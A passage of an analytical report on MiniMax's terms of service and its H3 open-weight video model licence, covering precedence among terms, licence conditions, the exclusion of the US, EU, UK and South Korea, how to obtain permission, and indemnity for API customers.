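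One login works across services, and the account holder is responsible for all activity under the account, so a designer who lends a colleague the password for a coding task may have to answer for the colleague's videos. People who use the services for an employer also promise that they have authority to bind it to the terms. MiniMax doesn't specify whether a ban from one service would also close the others.

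If the common terms conflict with the product terms, the product terms prevail for that service. MiniMax may also issue "Supplemental Terms" for a particular service or feature, on matters such as payment, acceptable use or beta testing, and these prevail over the common terms too. MiniMax states only that supplemental terms apply in addition to the product terms, so it is less clear which prevail if the two conflict. The supplemental terms probably would, since they are more specific. For Agent, a different product, MiniMax states that the subscription terms prevail over the terms of service.

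Suppose MiniMax adds an experimental dance tool to Hailuo AI, with a notice that clips from the tool are for personal use only, and a user wants to sell one to a shoe shop. The common terms have no rule on selling clips. If the Hailuo terms have none either, the notice adds a restriction, and the user can't sell the clip. If the Hailuo terms allow sales, they conflict with the notice, and the user could point out that MiniMax never expressly gave supplemental terms priority over product terms. That argument would probably fail, because the notice deals specifically with this tool. The notice would not cover clips from the ordinary generator.

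A careful user would therefore read any notice attached to a feature first, then the Hailuo terms, and then the common terms. The Hailuo terms may be older or newer than the date on the common terms, because MiniMax can update each document separately.

### What the H3 licence allows

*中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, dates the release of the H3 weights to August 3. According to the report, the H3 licence lets people in most countries use, copy, modify and distribute the model without asking MiniMax first.

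Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* gives the fullest account of the clauses, quoting the licence section by section as it stood on August 5. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3 for $0.14 per second of video, so it has a reason to make the downloadable version sound inconvenient. Its quotations are probably reliable, since any reader could check them against the public licence, but its interpretations need more caution.

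Licensees own the modified versions of H3 that they make and may sell services based on them. MiniMax claims no rights over their outputs. The licence is clearer about ownership than what is known of the Hailuo terms, but it doesn't apply to clips from the Hailuo website.

Most of the conditions apply to people who build products with H3. They must pass the licence on to everyone who receives the model, display "MiniMax H3" prominently in their product's interface and make their own users follow the main restrictions. They must also build and test safeguards against abuse, provide a way to report it and suspend repeat offenders. A two-person start-up might find this harder than running the model. MiniMax only encourages licensees to label clips as AI-generated, which seems lax for a realistic video model.

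Licensees may not infringe other people's intellectual property or use H3 or its outputs to improve another AI model. Atlas Cloud mentions no rule on sexual content, but its article is about commercial work and may omit one. On MiniMax's Hugging Face discussion page *Any License Question Ask here!*, the creator of an "uncensored" version of another video model soon asked about making a similar version of H3 and offering it on a website with "filters for legality". MiniMax does not seem to have replied.

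Companies whose commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year need separate written permission from MiniMax. By this account, a small advertising studio in Brazil could run H3 for its clients without asking or paying anyone.

Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) gives a stricter rule, that anyone who runs H3 locally for business or client work needs a commercial licence. Comfy, the company behind the ComfyUI software for running image and video models, became the only official reseller of those licences in August. Its page mentions no revenue threshold for H3, though it says MiniMax's music model is free for commercial use by companies below $20 million. Comfy earns money from H3 licences, and Atlas Cloud cites its threshold by section number, so Atlas Cloud's account is the better evidence of what the August licence required. The Brazilian studio would still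 be wise to get an answer from MiniMax in writing.

### The four excluded markets

The licence doesn't cover the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Shinku quoted its definition of "Excluded Territories" in a Hugging Face question, *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, and the definition matches Atlas Cloud's account. MiniMax also confirms the list, although in its explanation it mistakenly asked why the licence was "limited to" those places, rather than why it excluded them.

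Atlas Cloud reports that the exclusion also covers outputs, quoting a clause that forbids licensees to use or display "any of their Outputs or results outside the Applicable Territory". A studio could make a clip legally in Singapore and then break the licence by running it as an advert in Berlin. Read literally, the clause would also bar a hobbyist in Brazil from posting a clip on Instagram, where Americans can see it. MiniMax would have more trouble enforcing the clause against people who only repost the clip, because they never accepted the licence and MiniMax claims no rights over outputs.

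Users on MiniMax's discussion page understood the clause the same way. One asked whether people in the excluded places needed a formal licence "just to post research outputs", and why the application form was on another company's site. The reply addressed only the form's web address and did not correct the user's reading of the licence, though it could easily have done so.

Only Atlas Cloud describes the indemnity clause, so the evidence for it is weaker. By its account, licensees must defend MiniMax against other people's claims arising from their use of H3 and cover its losses. They also get no warranty that the model is free of infringement. This account is believable because the Hailuo terms that Nanonoble quoted in court contain a similar duty. Nanonoble is also the licensor of H3, but disputes go to the courts of Hong Kong, not those of the United States or Singapore.

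### Why MiniMax left them out

Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, wrote on X that the company had excluded the United States mainly because of the copyright lawsuit with the Hollywood studios, according to CBINEWS's *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (2026), a Chinese trade report. MiniMax said it excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea because of unsettled rules on likeness, copyright and content safety.

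The lawsuit is a convincing reason for the exclusion. Judge Blumenfeld had just found it plausible that MiniMax encouraged infringement, and offering Americans a copy of the model that runs without MiniMax's filters would have given the studios another argument. The exclusion lets MiniMax say that it did not invite Americans to use that copy. It does not affect the claims over training or over the clips that Hailuo AI has already made.

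The regulatory reason is vaguer. MiniMax names only one law, the EU's AI Act, and doesn't identify any duty in it that H3 would fail to meet. If the concern is regulatory uncertainty, as the company suggests, that uncertainty could last for years.

MiniMax may also have a commercial motive. 钛媒体's *免费的代价*, a Chinese analysis from September 2026, argues that open licences are becoming a way for Chinese AI companies, including MiniMax, to charge for their models. The Comfy deal was announced in the same month as the weights, which fits this view. But the two motives are compatible, and a wish to sell licences wouldn't explain why MiniMax chose these four markets.

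Comfy's summary of the music model's licence has the same $20 million threshold but mentions no excluded countries. If the licence itself excludes none, that gives Lee's explanation some support, because the studios' lawsuit is about images and video.

### How to get permission, and whether anyone checks

People in the excluded places can apply for a formal licence. They must commit to "robust compliance controls and guardrails" that meet local law, and MiniMax says it reviews how they plan to use the model before approving them.

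Lee described a much looser process. When a user asked what an independent developer would have to demonstrate, he answered, "apply will auto get access". The form also required a company name, which confused people who had no company, and Atlas Cloud reports that Lee told them to enter "Personal/None". If approval was automatic, nobody was checking the guardrails, and the form mainly gave MiniMax a record of who had promised to comply, which may still be useful to the company during its lawsuit.

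Comfy offers a second route, since it sells its licences "globally". Its Professional plan covers up to ten users and "distilled" versions of the model, which developers train to imitate the full model with less computing. Enterprise customers get the full versions too. Neither plan lets a customer sell access to H3 itself. In its announcement, Comfy promises full commercial rights to outputs, which should solve the Berlin problem for a studio that pays. It doesn't mention there the compliance controls that MiniMax requires from direct applicants.

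### "Not meaningfully open"

Several developers felt misled. One complained on the discussion page that MiniMax had promoted H3 heavily as an open-weight release and then excluded a large part of the community it wanted to attract. The user argued that weights many of those developers can't legally use "are not meaningfully open".

This criticism is fair. Open weights usually appeal to people because they can build on a model without negotiating with its maker, but developers in four of the most important markets have to negotiate to use H3. H3 is still more open than a model available only on its maker's servers, particularly for someone in Brazil or India.

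MiniMax had already explained its choice in the Q&A at the top of the same page. It wrote that it could either wait until the law was clear everywhere or release the model where possible and expand later. It chose the second and described the limits as "not yet" rather than "not ever". It also promised to announce any change to the licence openly. It gave no timetable, and when the same user asked for one, the reply covered only how to apply for a licence.

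Another user objected that the exclusion would not work, because nothing stops people in those countries from downloading the files and only companies will bother to comply. CBINEWS reports that some users could no longer download H3 in the normal way, but doesn't explain why. Blocking downloads on one website would do little, since people elsewhere can legally share copies. Comfy says the model runs even on a 3060, a graphics card found in many gaming PCs, so a private user would be very hard to detect.

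MiniMax acknowledges in its Q&A that developers can deploy and change the weights independently once they are public, and gives this as its reason for limiting the licence. The limit therefore affects businesses with lawyers far more than someone making fake videos of a neighbour.

### The same model on MiniMax's servers

An American whom the public licence bars from running H3 at home can pay MiniMax to run it. The company says its API, the paid connection for software developers, is available worldwide with built-in safeguards, which it lists as protection against misuse involving minors, "copyright-related compliance measures" and content safety controls.

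The copyright measures are the most interesting item, because the studios complained in 2025 that Hailuo AI had no filter for their characters. MiniMax doesn't explain how the measures work or how often they fail. Atlas Cloud describes one of MiniMax's own H3 demonstration clips, made from a photograph of a shoe and a prompt that named a well-known sportswear site as a style reference. The video showed a legible Nike logo and product name, though the prompt hadn't asked for a logo. It is an odd clip to publish given MiniMax's legal problems, but it doesn't prove that the filters failed, because the model may have copied the logo from the photograph.

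VN.ai found an improvement in Seedance 2.5, which suggests that ByteDance changed what its model produces. MiniMax's territorial limit only restricts who may run H3.

API customers also get better legal protection than people who download the model. Under the Open Platform terms, effective March 30, 2026, MiniMax promises to defend customers against claims that their use of the platform infringes a patent or copyright. According to Atlas Cloud, the customer must report the claim promptly, give MiniMax sole control of the defence, help with it, have paid its bills and have stayed within the agreed use. The promise doesn't cover trademark or likeness claims, or claims that arise from the customer's own data. A customer sued over the Nike logo or a stranger's face would probably have to pay for its own defence.

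Customers of the hosted API keep ownership of their inputs and outputs, but MiniMax may use both to "develop, and improve" its services. An agency working on an unreleased product might prefer to run the model itself for privacy alone.

None of this protection automatically extends to someone who makes a clip on the Hailuo website, where the Hailuo terms apply. A promise to defend developers who use the API is not evidence of a similar promise to website subscribers, even if both services use the same model.

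MiniMax does not appear to have announced any change to the H3 licence by early December. The newest sign of its intentions is H3-Image, an image generator it released on November 10. EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reports that the new model's licence excludes the same four markets. *MiniMax H3-Image开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (罗, 2026) reports that H3-Image is derived from H3 and is also available through Hailuo.
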